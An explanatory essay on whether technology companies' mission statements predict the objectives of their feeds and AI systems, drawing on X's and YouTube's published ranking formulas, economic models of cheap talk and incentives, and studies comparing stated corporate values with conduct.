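# Do Company Mission Statements Predict What Their AI Systems Optimize?

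## What a mission says and what a system optimizes

A mission statement is a company's short public statement of why it exists and whom it serves. Technology companies publish theirs on their websites and also run AI systems (feeds, search engines, ad systems, chat assistants) that engineers train toward measurable targets. In a risk assessment required by European Union law, the social network X (2025) gave its mission as "to promote and protect the public conversation". In May 2026, X released the code for its main feed, For You, with notes describing a model that predicts how likely a user is to like, reply to, repost, share or linger on a post (X, 2026). The system adds up those predictions to score each post, and the feed shows the highest-scoring posts first.

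The score is consistent with the mission, since people who reply to posts are having a public conversation of a sort. But nobody could have worked out the score from the mission, which would fit a feed that favored civil posts or a wide range of opinion just as well. The question is how far a stated purpose helps an outsider guess a system's revealed objective, the goal that best explains how the system was built and how it behaves, regardless of what its maker says.

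### Seven missions

Google, YouTube, Meta and Amazon publish a mission on their corporate sites, and TikTok's *Our philosophy* and OpenAI's *About* are similar pages. Google's co-founder Larry Page used almost the present wording of its mission in a talk transcribed in Stanford eCorner's *Google Mission* (2002), and Google's *Company Overview* had the exact wording by December 2004. Meta's and Amazon's missions have changed. The World Economic Forum's *Meta*, a company profile, gives an earlier Meta mission, and in December 2022 Amazon's *Who We Are* listed two aims in addition to the one about customers.

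| Company | Current mission | Other wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Google | "organize the world's information and make it universally accessible and useful" | Unchanged since at least 2004 |
| YouTube | "To give everyone a voice and show them the world" | In use by YouTube in December 2016. In 2008 YouTube wanted to be the best platform for people to "broadcast their videos around the world" |
| Meta | "Build the future of human connection and the technology that makes it possible" | Earlier: "give people the power to build community and bring the world closer together" |
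| TikTok | "Inspire Creativity & Bring Joy" | On a Danish TikTok page from April 2022: "empower and share the world's imagination, knowledge, and moments that matter" |
| X | "to promote and protect the public conversation" | The same in 2022, under the name Twitter. The rules page of X has "to serve the public conversation" |
| Amazon | "to be Earth's most customer-centric company" | Amazon dates this to its launch in 1995. In 2022 it also aimed to be "Earth's best employer" and "Earth's safest place to work" |
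| OpenAI | "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity" | Longer versions in its tax filings for 2016 to 2023 |

OpenAI's changes are unusually easy to follow because a US nonprofit has to describe its mission or main activities in its yearly tax return. Willison (2026) compared the filings for 2016 through 2024 in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*. Every version up to 2023 described OpenAI as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In 2021 the aim changed from helping the world build safe AI to building and deploying it. The 2022 filing added the word "safely", and the 2024 filing cut the text to the one sentence in the table.

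OpenAI's filings before 2022 had "safe AI technology" and no "safely", according to the wordings printed in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026), although Gioino wrote in the same article that "safely" had been in every earlier filing. Gioino quotes Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor at Tufts University, who takes the removal of "safely" as a signal that OpenAI now puts profit above the safety of its products. OpenAI answers that the words changed "to serve the same goal". The short sentence used in 2024 also appears in the Charter that OpenAI adopted years earlier, and OpenAI still describes itself on its *About* page as building "safe and beneficial AGI". Settling the dispute would take evidence about how OpenAI trains its models and decides to release them, which edits to a tax form can't provide.

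### How a feed puts posts in order

A feed chooses in stages from far more posts than anyone could read. It first gathers candidates, which on X come from two pools: recent posts by accounts the user follows, and posts by everyone else, which a retrieval model finds by comparing numerical summaries of the user's history and of each post. According to an essay on recommendation algorithms from the Knight First Amendment Institute, written in the early 2020s, scoring every post would take too long, so a quick, rough selection cuts the pool to a few hundred. X's system then removes duplicates, old posts, posts from blocked accounts and posts the user has already seen.

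A larger model takes over from there. For each remaining post it estimates the probability that this user will take each of fifteen actions, which range from liking and replying to muting the author and reporting the post. The ranking score combines the estimates:

score = Σᵢ wᵢ × P(actionᵢ)

P(actionᵢ) is the predicted probability of action i, and wᵢ is its weight. On X, likes, reposts and shares have positive weights, while blocks, mutes and reports have negative weights that lower a post's score. The system then lowers the scores of repeated posts by one author, adjusts the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, sorts the posts by score and keeps the highest-ranked ones. A final filter removes spam, deleted posts and gore.

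The probabilities and the weights have different origins. The model learns its probabilities from records of what users did, and its training rewards correct predictions, so an angry reply is as good a training example as a friendly one. A company can apply its judgment through the weights. People set them by hand in the formula Facebook introduced in 2018, according to the Knight essay. A company could keep the same model but make the weight on replies negative, and its feed would then show fewer arguments.

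Such a score consists almost entirely of engagement, meaning recorded user actions such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and time spent. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, companies rely on engagement because their broader goals, which may include ad revenue, satisfied users who return or some civic benefit, give little guidance on whether to show a particular post to a particular person now. Engagement can be measured for every post shown, so it serves as a proxy, a measurable substitute for a goal that is hard to measure.

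Proxies fail when people find ways to raise the number without serving the goal. According to the essay, YouTube ranked videos before 2012 by how likely a viewer was to click on them. Clickbait thumbnails spread, and YouTube switched to expected watch time, the number of minutes it predicted a person would watch. A proxy can also fail when nobody is gaming it. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports a study that found X's feed wrongly treats outrage as a sign of interest. Chat assistants don't rank posts, but their makers also have to choose a proxy, often a prediction of how people would rate an answer.

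### Five levels of "optimize"

"This company optimizes watch time" can be true of one part of a company and false of another. "Optimizes" can refer to at least five different things, shown here with an imagined video app.

| Level | What it is | In the imagined app |
|---|---|---|
| Company goal | What owners and executives want overall | Advertising revenue over several years |
| Team target | A figure that one team has to move by a deadline | Hours watched per user this quarter |
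| Launch metric | The measure that decides whether a change stays after a test on users | Share of users who come back within a week |
| Ranking score | The number by which the system orders items | Weighted sum of predicted clicks, likes and minutes |
| Training objective | The quantity that training raises or lowers by adjusting a model's parameters | Error in predicting minutes watched |

Companies usually measure a launch metric with an A/B test, an experiment in which randomly chosen users get a changed version of a product and the rest do not. Because the assignment is random, the company can attribute a clear difference between the groups to the change. Suppose the app's engineers try fifty sets of weights over three years and keep the ones that bring people back. The ranking score will then favor return visits, even though none of its terms measures them, and an outsider who read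 the code would see only clicks, likes and minutes.

A training objective can differ from what makes a good product, as Netflix found. In 2006 it offered a million dollars for the most accurate predictions of how its users would rate films. The technique behind all the top entries was very good at that objective but, according to the Knight essay, made a poor product because it couldn't give viewers a reason why they would like a film.

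A company's business goals can also differ from what its systems optimize. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022), a survey with contributors from Meta, Google and Spotify, notes that a subscription service needs its customers to stay, but that recommender designs of the time struggled with long-term outcomes. Even when a company earns all its revenue from ads, it often uses one system to pick the posts and another to pick the ads, each with its own objective. So "Meta optimizes for revenue" may describe the company accurately but not the model that orders a feed.

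A system's effects on its users are also distinct from what it optimizes. Nature Asia's *X's algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026) summarizes research on nearly 5,000 X users, in which turning on the For You feed appeared to shift opinions in a conservative direction. The shift lasted after people went back to a chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first. This is much stronger evidence that the feed affects opinions than that it was designed to. A score built only from likes and replies could produce the same shift if posts of one political kind drew more of them. The Knight essay treats most such outcomes as emergent, produced jointly by the ranking and by users and creators adapting to it.

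### Three tests of "predict"

The simplest test is whether a mission names what the company measures. All seven missions in the table fail, since none mentions clicks, minutes, replies, purchases or ratings. A fairer test is whether a mission at least narrows the possibilities. YouTube's and X's missions are almost interchangeable, and one of Meta's principles is also that people deserve "to have a voice". Yet according to the Knight essay, YouTube ranks by expected watch time and Twitter by a mix of interactions. The essay attributes the difference to the product, since Twitter wasn't a video service. In general, it finds the platforms' objectives much more alike than different. Someone who knew only that YouTube shows videos and sells ads would probably have guessed watch time, and a mission counts as a predictor only if it improves on that guess.

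The trade-off test examines which a company chooses when its mission and revenue conflict. Companies tend to write as though the two never conflict. In 2022 Twitter called its business and revenue "interconnected with our mission", and Meta's principles present advertising as what keeps its services free. The companies may often be right, but as long as mission and revenue rise together, outsiders can't tell a feed built for the mission from one built for money. The informative cases are those where an A/B test showed that a change served the mission but reduced engagement or income, and there is a record of what the company did next.

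Mission statements rarely commit a company in advance to how it will resolve tradeoffs. OpenAI's old line about financial return came closest, but the company dropped it from its 2024 filing. In 2021 Facebook described its principles as beliefs it would "make tradeoffs to pursue". Meta now says they "guide our approach to how we build".

The change test is whether a system's objective changes after the company's mission does, so it requires the dates of both changes. A mission rewritten after the ranking changed only describes what the company had already done. Facebook changed both its mission and its ranking in the late 2010s, which makes it the natural case to study.

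The test also works in reverse, since an objective can change while the mission stays the same. Missions can outlast owners. The joint venture that took over TikTok's US service in January 2026 repeats the old mission in TikTok's *Terms of Service Report* (2026), and Twitter said after it changed owners in 2022 that its commitment to its mission "has not changed". X's government affairs office was still using the language of public conversation and the town square in an April 2026 letter to a British parliamentary committee (Fernández, *Follow-ups from March Committee hearing*, 2026).

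X has changed how it ranks posts. A second essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute examined the formula Twitter made public in 2023 and concluded that it apparently left out dwell, the prediction that a user will pause on a post while scrolling. The essay called this a good choice because people linger over trashy posts they would never share. In January 2026, PPC Land reported, X published the code of a new system built on the language model Grok, and the notes from May 2026 list dwell among the fifteen predicted actions. How much dwell matters depends on its weight, but X's mission alone would not have shown that anything had changed.

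## Whether stated purposes predict company conduct in general

X kept its mission while it changed how it ranks posts, but X is only one company. Researchers have compared published values and purposes with conduct at hundreds of large companies, mostly in industries that have little to do with feeds or chat assistants. Economists had reasons to expect a weak link between stated purpose and conduct well before anyone gathered this data.

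### Cheap talk

Economists call talk cheap when it doesn't directly affect anyone's payoff, but it can still be informative. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives the example of a company, Rayco, that wants to hire a worker, Sally, for either a demanding job that suits someone of high ability or an easier job that suits someone of low ability. Only Sally knows her ability. If the wrong job would bore or overwhelm her, she has no reason to lie, and Rayco can believe her. But if the demanding job pays better and Rayco can't easily monitor performance, Sally will want that job whatever her ability. She will then claim high ability either way, so Rayco learns nothing from the claim.

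A technology company usually gains if the public believes that it built its feed for users' benefit, whether or not it did. A company that cares about its users and a company that only wants their time will therefore publish much the same mission statement. Wolitzky (2024) states the general result in *Lecture 4*, a set of MIT lecture slides, that talk conveys no information in any equilibrium if the speaker wants the same response from the listener whatever the truth is.

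Between these extremes, Farrell and Rabin describe a case in which Sally wants to exaggerate, but only a little. Exact claims fail because Rayco would discount them and Sally would inflate them further, but rough categories can work because claiming the next one up might land her in a job she can't do. Mission statements are much like this. Google has no reason to mislead anyone about being in the information business, so its mission is a reliable guide to that much. Companies are more tempted to flatter themselves about what they do when users' interests and their own diverge, and their missions are vague about that.

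Farrell and Rabin note that people seem to lie less than theory suggests they should. People also have more reason to keep their word if breaking it brings a penalty. For mission statements the legal penalty is often small, since courts can treat such language as puffery, a claim too vague or boastful for a reasonable person to rely on.

### Effort goes where the rewards are

A company can sincerely believe in its mission and still not carry it out, because its staff respond to what it measures and rewards. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses a dispute over paying teachers based on their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favor of whatever the tests covered.

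In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model a worker gives attention t₁ to a task that nobody can measure and t₂ to a task that the employer can measure. Both are equally tiring, so the worker's cost depends only on the total, t₁ + t₂. The wage is

wage = αx + β

where x is the measured result of t₂, α is the bonus rate and β is a fixed sum. With any positive α, an hour on the measured task earns something extra and an hour on the other task earns nothing, so t₁ falls to zero.

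An employer who needs work that can't be measured may do best to pay no bonus for the work that can. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's example, a homeowner can measure whether a contractor finishes on time but not whether the contractor is courteous and careful, and a job done with no care is worthless. The best contract is then a flat fee with no bonus for punctuality, even though punctuality is valuable and easy to check. They find a similar pattern in fast food. Managers of company-owned McDonald's and Burger King restaurants typically got no explicit bonus on sales or profit, while franchisees paid royalties of at most 10% of sales and kept the rest. A manager with strong sales incentives might neglect the long-term value of a restaurant that belongs to someone else.

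Technology companies usually don't measure progress on their missions. A team with a target for hours watched will work on increasing hours watched, and it can neglect the mission without anyone on the team rejecting it.

The flat fee works because people will do some unrewarded work and accept direction about it. A machine-learning model won't, so a quality that its training objective omits will improve only if it happens to rise with something the objective includes. Holmstrom and Milgrom's other remedy, giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another, applies better to models. X's separate filter for spam and gore is a rough equivalent for feeds.

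### A sincere company can misread its users

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan show in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) that a company can fail its users even if it has no profit motive and wants only to make them better off. They compare the company to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, when the guest was hoping someone would take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would have been fine.

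Their model splits the user into an impulsive self, which grabs the next item if it appeals, and a considered self, which decides whether to visit at all and whose preferences count as the user's real ones. Four numbers describe a session:

- v is the average value of an item to the considered self.
- W is the value of whatever else the user could be doing.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the considered self still has something to gain from more.
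- p is the chance that an item triggers the impulse to take another, which Kleinberg and colleagues call moreishness.

A session has two phases. The considered self benefits for 1/(1 − q) items on average and is then done. The impulsive self may carry on for another p/(1 − p) items, each of which wastes time worth W. This gives the expected benefit S and the expected session length T:

E[S] = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

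E[T] = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

If the first formula comes out negative, the user stays away and both quantities are zero. The company sees T but not S. Here is what that means with v = 2 and W = 1:

| Content | q | p | Session length (items) | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 4/5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Holds real interest for longer | 5/6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Somewhat moreish | 4/5 | 1/2 | 6 | 4 |
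| Very moreish | 4/5 | 4/5 | 9 | 1 |
| As moreish as the user will tolerate | 4/5 | 5/6 | 10 | 0 |

In the second and third rows, an A/B test would show sessions growing from five items to six. A company that used session length as its launch metric would keep both changes, though one helped users and the other hurt them. If the company can only make its content more moreish, sessions are longest at the point where users get nothing out of them. If it goes a little further, users quit altogether, and the company sees steady success followed by a sudden, puzzling collapse.

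Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the most engaging content differs from the most beneficial content, the engaging content must either be more moreish, meaning that it makes people want more, or hold their interest longer while giving them less per item. For example, one short, clear video is best for someone who wants to pair earphones with a phone, but several poor ones would produce a longer session. Conversely, if no content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value, maximizing engagement serves users nearly as well as possible.

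They suggest using surveys to find out which situation a company is in. Surveys yield far less data than clicks, probably too little to optimize directly, but enough to check whether changes that raise engagement also leave people more satisfied.

This argument rests on a mathematical model rather than data, and it assumes that what people want on reflection should count over what they do on impulse. A person who likes an hour of mindless scrolling might object. Real companies also have data beyond session length, including who comes back and who deletes an account. Still, the argument weakens the common inference that a company with a high-minded mission must have been lying if its feed optimizes clicks. A sincere company could have built the same feed because it assumed that users' behavior showed what they wanted.

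### How a mission could matter anyway

The best case for stated values starts from the problem Holmstrom and Milgrom identified. Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales (2013), in *The Value of Corporate Culture*, consider a company known for excellent customer care. Each employee can save effort by giving slightly worse service, which hardly anyone will notice and which damages the company's reputation only slowly. No bonus scheme prevents this well. The company might do better to declare service a value that staff must always respect and never trade off against profit.

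Such a declaration could work through hiring, by attracting people who already care about service and find it easier to provide. It could also establish a norm. A court can enforce a contract only if it can verify a breach, but colleagues can shun someone for any violation of a norm that they can see. At a company that builds feeds, an engineer who proposed a manipulative feature might meet with such disapproval, and some features would never get built. Guiso and colleagues add that norms should be coarse so that violations are easy to spot, which is a more charitable explanation for vague missions than cheap talk.

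Norms of this kind need managers to follow them too, which sometimes costs money. Gartenberg, Prat and Serafeim (2019), in *Corporate Purpose and Financial Performance*, draw on earlier work to argue that a purpose is credible only if the company sometimes makes decisions that don't maximize profit. Their example is CVS, the US pharmacy chain, which gave up a multibillion-dollar cigarette business to commit itself to promoting health. A company that only wanted to look caring could have put the same words on its website at no cost, but would have found it expensive to give up the sales.

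### Published values and what employees see

If missions and values shape hiring and norms, employees should notice. *When It Comes to Culture, Does Your Company Walk the Talk?* (Sull, Turconi and Sull, 2020, MIT Sloan Management Review) tested this on the 531 large organizations in the 2019 Culture 500, an index of corporate culture. Of these, 444 had published official values. The index covers nine of the most commonly cited values, including innovation, respect, collaboration and customer orientation.

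Sull and colleagues measured how much a company emphasized each value by splitting 100% equally among the values it listed. Innovation counted for 25% at Charles Schwab, which listed four values, and for 5% at Quicken Loans, which listed nineteen. Unlisted values counted for zero. They measured conduct with more than 1.2 million employee reviews from the job site Glassdoor. If half of the reviews that mentioned integrity at a company were positive about it, the company scored 50% on integrity. They then ranked each company on both measures against others in its industry, across 33 industries, and checked whether the two rankings agreed.

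The values that companies emphasized hardly predicted how their own staff rated them on those values. All nine correlations were very weak, and those for collaboration, customer orientation, execution and diversity were negative. For example, companies that emphasized customers more got slightly lower ratings for customer orientation, on average. Sull and colleagues conclude that there is no correlation between the values a company emphasizes and how well it lives up to them.

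According to a footnote, however, the correlations for agility and innovation were statistically significant at the 1% level and the one for respect at the 5% level, and all three were positive. So for a third of the values there probably was a real link, but a tiny one. With 444 companies, a correlation of about 0.12 is enough to reach the 1% level. If the link is about that strong and the scores follow a bell curve, someone who compared two companies in an industry and bet on the one that emphasized innovation more would be right about 54 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance.

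The study's design limits what it shows about this question. Glassdoor reviewers choose to write, and they describe what a company is like to work for. A company could treat its staff well and still run a feed that makes its users miserable. Sull and colleagues also studied values, which are mostly single words such as "integrity", rather than missions. Results for the whole sample can also hide exceptions. *How Leaders Champion Culture*, a later MIT Sloan Management Review article from the same research project, names HubSpot, Lego, Bain, Hermès and Cummins among the few companies that, according to their employees, consistently live up to their stated values.

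Guiso and colleagues had reached a similar result with different data. For an early draft, *The Value of Corporate Values* (2011), they read the websites of every company in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, and found that 85% advertised values. They compared these with surveys by the Great Place to Work Institute, a consulting firm that asks employees to rate statements about their employer. The advertised values often had a directly matching statement, such as "This is a physically safe place to work" for safety. Across companies, they found no correlation between the values on the website and the values employees perceived. Managers' answers matched the website no better than other employees' did, so the mismatch wasn't simply a failure to communicate the values to lower-level staff.

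The researchers checked whether bad data could explain the result. Neither the website statements nor the survey scores were random, since companies that spent more on research were more likely to advertise innovation, and companies with better survey scores tended to perform better. The researchers suggest that some companies advertise a value to cover up a poor record, and they give the oil company BP and safety as an example. Enough companies like that would cancel out the honest ones, so a statement could have no predictive value even if it had done some good inside the companies that meant it.

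In the 2013 version, Guiso and colleagues compared advertised values with four outcomes that outsiders can measure. They found no link with profitability, the frequency of class-action lawsuits, or Tobin's q, which compares a company's market value with the cost of its assets. Customer satisfaction, however, was higher at companies that advertised integrity. This is the most encouraging result in this literature for the idea that missions predict something about products, but customers may rate a company more favorably because they have read about its integrity.

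Employees' views of management were more informative. Guiso and colleagues studied 679 companies that had applied to the institute's ranking, looking at whether staff agreed that "Management's actions match its words" and that management was honest and ethical. Perceived integrity one standard deviation higher was associated with Tobin's q 0.19 standard deviations higher and profitability 0.09 higher. Publicly traded companies scored 0.21 standard deviations lower on integrity than similar private ones. These are correlations, and successful companies may have happier staff, although the link remained after a correction for employees' general tendency to answer positively.

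### Purpose as employees perceive it

Gartenberg and colleagues study purpose, which differs slightly from values. They define it as a concrete goal beyond profit maximization and measure it by what employees believe, because they think a company can post values on its website without acting on them. They used 456,666 survey responses from the Great Place to Work Institute, covering 429 listed US companies over six years. A company scored high if its employees agreed with four statements, such as "My work has special meaning: this is not just a job."

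Even this measure had no relation to return on assets or Tobin's q. A relation appeared only when Gartenberg and colleagues separated purposeful companies whose employees also reported camaraderie from those whose employees also reported clarity, meaning that management made its expectations plain and knew how to get where it was going. The companies with purpose and clarity did better afterwards, and a portfolio of their shares beat the market by up to 7.6% a year after adjusting for risk. Only the beliefs of middle managers and salaried professionals mattered. Those of senior executives made no difference, though senior executives reported the strongest sense of purpose.

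This makes a mission statement harder for an outsider to rely on, because the words come from the top, where belief in the purpose has no detectable connection with results, while the middle ranks at a technology company include many of the engineers and product managers who choose metrics. Later work by Gartenberg and Serafeim, reported in ProMarket (2021), found that the combination of purpose and clarity is markedly weaker in companies owned by public shareholders or private equity. It also fades toward the lower ranks in public companies but not in private ones. Google, YouTube, Meta and Amazon are all public companies or parts of one.

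### The Business Roundtable's pledge

In August 2019 the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large US companies, issued a new statement on the purpose of a corporation. In 1997 it had said that the paramount duty of managers and boards was to stockholders. The new statement added commitments to customers, employees, suppliers and communities. More than 180 chief executives signed it, including Jeff Bezos of Amazon and Tim Cook of Apple, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Business puts the shareholder value myth in the grave* (2019). Because so many companies adopted the same words on the same day, the pledge is a better test of whether stated purposes predict conduct than any single company's mission statement.

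A year later, Bebchuk and Tallarita argued in *‘Stakeholder’ Capitalism Seems Mostly for Show* (2020) that chief executives who intended to change their companies' purpose would have consulted their boards first. In *‘Stakeholder’ Talk Proves Empty Again* (2021), they concluded that the signatories were still putting shareholders first after two years. *Will Corporations Deliver Value to All Stakeholders?* (2022) sets out the underlying disagreement. Supporters of the pledge want to rely on corporate leaders to use their discretion to benefit employees and communities, but critics doubt that leaders have any incentive to do so.

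Dammann and Lawrence (2024) asked whether companies that signed behaved differently from companies that didn't. Signatories were slightly more likely to end their business in Russia after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. They also had higher scores for their treatment of employees, communities, human rights and the environment, both when they signed and later.

The two findings are compatible. Signing may have changed nothing, as Bebchuk and Tallarita argue, and still have been more common among companies that already behaved somewhat better. Signing would then predict conduct without causing it. But leaving Russia was a single decision under intense public pressure, and the difference between signatories and other companies was slight. The scores also have a weakness, because ratings of this kind rely heavily on what companies report about themselves, and companies that like signing statements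 probably also like publishing sustainability reports.

### Mission statements and profit

Management researchers have mostly asked whether having a mission statement makes a company more profitable. Rice University's business school describes a review of this work in a book by the marketing professors Vikas Mittal and Shrihari Sridhar. Among 59 companies in the Financial Times 1000, those with a mission statement were no more profitable than those without. A study of 136 large Canadian companies found no correlation between mission statements and return on assets. A meta-analysis, which pools earlier studies, covered 1,945 companies and managers and found a correlation of statistically zero. Other reviewers have found a small positive relation.

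But profit is the wrong measure of whether a company follows its mission. A company that took its mission seriously might earn less, at least for a while, as CVS presumably did when it stopped selling cigarettes. These studies also mostly compare companies that have a mission with companies that don't, which doesn't help here because every company that runs a major feed has one.

### From companies to AI systems

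This research supports starting from the assumption that a company's professed care for its users, on its own, predicts very little about how it behaves. Mission statements may predict even less about feeds and assistants, because some technology companies' missions are nearly interchangeable.

None of these researchers examined a ranking score or a training objective, and their samples exclude some important cases. Guiso and colleagues dropped 236 nonprofits and three government agencies from their survey data, and Gartenberg and colleagues kept only listed companies. The results are therefore weak evidence about public broadcasters, which also run recommendation systems, or about an AI lab that began as a nonprofit. A purpose may be legally binding in those organizations, or investors may have less power to override it.

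An AI system's objective can also be easier to check than a company's culture. Sull and colleagues needed more than a million reviews to estimate whether companies were living up to words like "respect", because respect can't be observed directly. A ranking score is a formula, and an outsider who can read it has much better evidence of what the system optimizes than any average across companies.

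## What companies publish about how their feeds rank

A few companies let outsiders read part of the formula that ranks their feeds. Engineers at YouTube have published papers on how they trained its recommender, and X has released code and weights. Meta and TikTok have mostly described their rankings in words.

### YouTube and watch time

*Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016) gives the most exact account of a training objective, though YouTube has changed its system since. It describes one model that finds candidate videos and another that ranks them.

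The ranking model learns from impressions, which are occasions when YouTube showed a user a video. Covington and colleagues weighted each clicked impression by the number of seconds the user watched, so that a click followed by an hour of viewing would count more than a click followed by two seconds. They gave every impression without a click a weight of one. They trained the model with logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no event.

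Take N impressions that look the same to the model. Users clicked on k of them and watched for S seconds in total. If p is the model's estimate of the weighted chance of a click, training looks for the p that maximizes

S log p + (N − k) log(1 − p)

The clicked impressions contribute S because each counts once for every second watched, and the others count once each. At the maximum, S/p equals (N − k)/(1 − p), which gives the odds:

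p/(1 − p) = S/(N − k)

The true average watch time per impression is S/N, since an impression without a click adds no seconds. When clicks are rare, N − k is close to N, so the odds, S/(N − k), are close to that average.

Suppose YouTube shows a video 1,000 times and gets 50 clicks and 10,000 seconds of viewing. The model learns odds of about 10.5, which is 10,000 divided by the 950 showings without a click. The true average is 10 seconds per showing. If the same 10,000 seconds had come from 500 clicks, the odds would be 20, twice the true average, so the method is accurate only when people click on a small share of the videos they are shown. The model's raw output is the logarithm of the odds. To rank videos for a user, the system applies the exponential function to that output, as *Deep Neural Networks for Youtube Recommendations (Paper Summary)* (2017) describes, which converts it back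 to an estimate in seconds.

The choice of objective can reverse the order of two videos. For example, 10% of people might click a video with a misleading thumbnail and then watch for 20 seconds, while 3% click another video and watch for five minutes. The first video ranks higher by predicted clicks but lower by predicted watch time, because it averages 2 seconds per impression and the second averages 9.

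Covington and colleagues wrote that ranking by clicks often promotes deceptive videos that people don't finish, so their ranking score was generally a simple function of expected watch time. They kept adjusting that function in response to A/B tests. They also used these tests, which measured clicks, watch time and other kinds of engagement, to decide whether a new model was better. In 2016, then, YouTube's training objective, ranking score and launch metrics were all about getting people to watch. Its mission that year was to give everyone a voice and show them the world.

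Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, found two explanations for YouTube's move from clicks to watch time in 2011 and 2012. One is that watch time was a better sign that viewers had found something worth finishing. The other is that longer sessions meant more ads, at a time when YouTube was trying to make advertising profitable at scale. Both can be true, and either motive would have led engineers to the same logistic regression. The paper can't settle whose benefit YouTube had in mind, and it leaves out YouTube's internal growth goals, which bear on the question.

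### Adding satisfaction

Three years later, another group at Google described a successor in *Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2019). Their model predicted engagement, such as clicks and time watched, and what they called satisfaction, such as likes and dismissals. A small side model estimated how many clicks a video got because it was near the top of the list, so that the system could discount them. A formula combined the predictions into one score, using weights that engineers tuned by hand to balance engagement against satisfaction. Zhao and colleagues did not publish the weights.

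YouTube explained its use of surveys in a 2021 blog post by Cristos Goodrow, then a vice president of engineering. The company asks some users to give a video they watched one to five stars, and counts the time they spent watching it as "valued watchtime" only if they give it four or five. Few people answer, so YouTube trained a model on the answers to predict how everyone else would have responded.

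This is close to what Kleinberg and colleagues recommended, and it is the best evidence in YouTube's publications that its objective moved toward users' interests. But Goodrow didn't reveal how much weight a predicted five-star answer gets relative to an extra minute of viewing, so his description could fit a system in which surveys dominate the ranking or one in which they only break ties.

### Twitter publishes its weights

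Twitter (now X) linked its ranking to its mission in a post for TensorFlow (2019), a machine-learning software library. Twitter's engineers wrote that the timeline's core function was "to serve the public conversation" by showing people the tweets most relevant to them, and that ranking by relevance led people to have more conversations and made them more likely to come back. A model estimated each tweet's relevance, so what the mission meant in practice depended on how that model scored relevance.

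Outsiders learned much more about how Twitter ranks posts on March 31, 2023, when the company released its code. According to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, no major social media platform had published its engagement formula before. CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm* reported that in the first version, a like was worth half a retweet, a reply was worth 27 retweets, and a reply that the tweet's author responded to was worth 75. Twitter soon halved the weight of a reply. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists the new weights as 0.5 for a like, 1 for a retweet and 13.5 for a reply.

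An example with two posts shows the effect of such weights. The model predicts a 10% chance that a user will like post A and a 1% chance that they will reply to it. For post B, it predicts a 4% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a reply.

| Weight on a like | Weight on a reply | Score of A | Score of B | First in the feed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.07 | A |
| 0.5 | 13.5 (revised 2023 formula) | 0.185 | 0.425 | B |
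| 0.5 | 5 (August 2026) | 0.10 | 0.17 | B |

The predictions are the same in every row. B comes first whenever a reply has more than three times the weight of a like.

X's mission is a better predictor here than in the comparisons so far. Someone who knew only that X wanted to promote public conversation might well have guessed that replies would count for more than likes. But the weight on a reply fell from 27 to 13.5 and later to 5 while the mission stayed the same, so the mission didn't indicate how much replies counted or that their weight was falling. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, confirmed that the site had once set its algorithm to favor replies and added that "this is no longer true", according to 404 Media's *X's algorithm feeds off ragebait and impacts Democrats more, study finds*. The August 2026 weights partly support him, since a reply has lost most of its 2023 weight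 but still has ten times the weight of a like.

Twitter's 2023 code also multiplied the scores of posts by subscribers to Twitter Blue, its paid tier, by a factor of two to four, which nobody would have guessed from the company's mission. As the Knight First Amendment Institute essay points out, this doesn't mean subscribers reached two to four times as many people. The effect on reach depends on the user, the tweet and how people react to what they see, and only Twitter could have measured it.

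### What X released in 2026

Before X published its new system in January 2026, its owner, Elon Musk, promised to release the code for recommending both ordinary posts and ads, and to do so again every four weeks, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). X kept the new weights in unpublished configuration files, as PPC Land's *X exposes algorithm secrets* reported. An update in May added a version of the system that outsiders could run from start to finish, but again gave the formula without its numbers.

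X wrote in its notes that it had "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics", as quoted in *X just open sourced its algorithm*. Features are the inputs to the model, such as a count of how often a user has liked an author's posts. X no longer chose these inputs by hand, but it still had to choose how much weight to give a predicted reply compared with a predicted like.

X finally published those values on August 13, 2026. The release also included the code that trains and serves Phoenix, its ranking model, according to Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, a Russian article whose title means that copying a link is worth 40 times a like. These are the main weights given by Antipov and by JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk through the code:

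| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Copying the post's link to share it | 20 |
| Replying, quoting, or sending the post by direct message | 5 each |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Sharing in general | 2 |
| Reposting | 1 |
| Liking | 0.5 |
| Clicking on the post | 0.4 |
| Opening an external link | 0.2 |
| Opening a photo or video | 0.05 |
| Each second spent on the post | 0.004 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 |
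| Choosing "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

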